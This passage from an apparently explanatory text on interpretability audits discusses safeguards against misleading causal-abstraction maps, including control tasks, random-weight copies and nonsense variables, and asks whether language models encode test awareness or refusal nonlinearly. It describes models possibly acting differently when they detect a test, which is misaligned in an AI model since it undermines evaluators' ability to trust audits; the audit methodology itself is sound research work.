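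In an audit, a map could combine a direction for benchmark formatting and one that makes refusals more likely into a single coordinate. Swapping that coordinate would change how often the model refuses, and the auditors would wrongly conclude that test awareness makes the model behave safely.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Interventions need capacity controls as much as probes do. If a map has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 95% on the audited model and 90% on randomly initialised copies, the useful result is the five-point difference. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues applied control tasks to interventions in 2024.

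| Safeguard | What it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the probe or map to labels only, and freeze it before intervening | A map that learns to steer the output | It may read a form of the property that the model doesn't use, so finding no effect is weak evidence |
| Test inputs and behaviours that played no part in fitting | A map that works only for familiar names or scenarios | The auditor has to predict the other effects beforehand and collect more prompts |
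| Train the same map on randomly initialised copies | A map powerful enough to control any network | One more training run for each copy |
| Train the same map on a nonsense variable | A map that joins unrelated directions | One more run for each variable, and an argument that the model has no reason to use it |
| Delete the map's coordinates and compare with random ones | Coordinates that can steer the model but that it doesn't need | Other copies of the property can hide real use |

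Freezing the map first is especially useful because the map then can't be fitted to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Freezing doesn't remove every risk, though. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suggest that an ordinary linear probe could by chance find a direction that also steers an unrelated output.

Random copies don't rule out parasite features either, because training may create the steering direction that the map uses. A nonsense variable is a better control for this. If an auditor can make a model's refusals depend on whether the prompt mentions an animal as easily as on whether the prompt is a test, the result for tests is no evidence that the model acts on test awareness.

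To test other behaviours, the auditor should write down what should change and what should stay the same. If the section-sign model uses the axis that a probe found, moving an activation along that axis to its typical value for ordinary use should suppress the sign on benchmarks from other sources without making the model worse at arithmetic. If arithmetic also gets worse, the edit has probably damaged the activation more generally.

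*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further remedies for contrived maps. Researchers can require each of the algorithm's variables to have its own part of the network, penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and change several variables at once to check how they interact. According to the paper, these remedies reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

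### Do language models use nonlinear encodings?

The clearest evidence that a network uses a nonlinear encoding comes from the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues. Edits designed for the onion code replaced the right token in these networks, while linear edits failed. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. Two papers from 2026 come closer to showing one, but neither is conclusive.

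The curves that Wurgaft and colleagues found clearly matter to the model's output. When they searched for activations that would make the output move naturally from one answer to the next, the search led back to the curve. But a curved encoding doesn't necessarily require a nonlinear probe. As with the circle of months, a linear probe can still pick out any one day. Copying both of the circle's coordinates from another prompt is also a linear intervention, and the result lies on the circle. The curvature matters when someone steers the activations through the points between days.

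In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, Kim (2026) trained an invertible nonlinear map of activations, changed one coordinate of its output and converted the result back into an activation. This strongly affected whether two chat models refused requests, while the same edit using a linear map trained in the same way had little effect. The nonlinearity therefore mattered to this method, but it doesn't follow that the models encode refusal nonlinearly, because established linear methods changed refusals about as much by editing many more activations.

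Kim's map worked best in the middle layers and largely failed in early ones, which he takes as a sign that it isn't powerful enough to produce the effect in just any layer. This is some evidence that the map's capacity is limited, but failure in a trained model's early layers doesn't show that the map would fail in a model with random weights, and the paper's main text doesn't include that control. Training also rewarded the map for its effects on later activations, so it could have learned to join unrelated directions.

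An auditor who reports that a large language model acts on nonlinearly encoded test awareness would therefore be making a claim with little precedent. To support it, the auditor would need to show that the best linear intervention fails at the same layer, that the nonlinear intervention works on new scenarios, and that the same map fails on a model with random weights and on nonsense variables.
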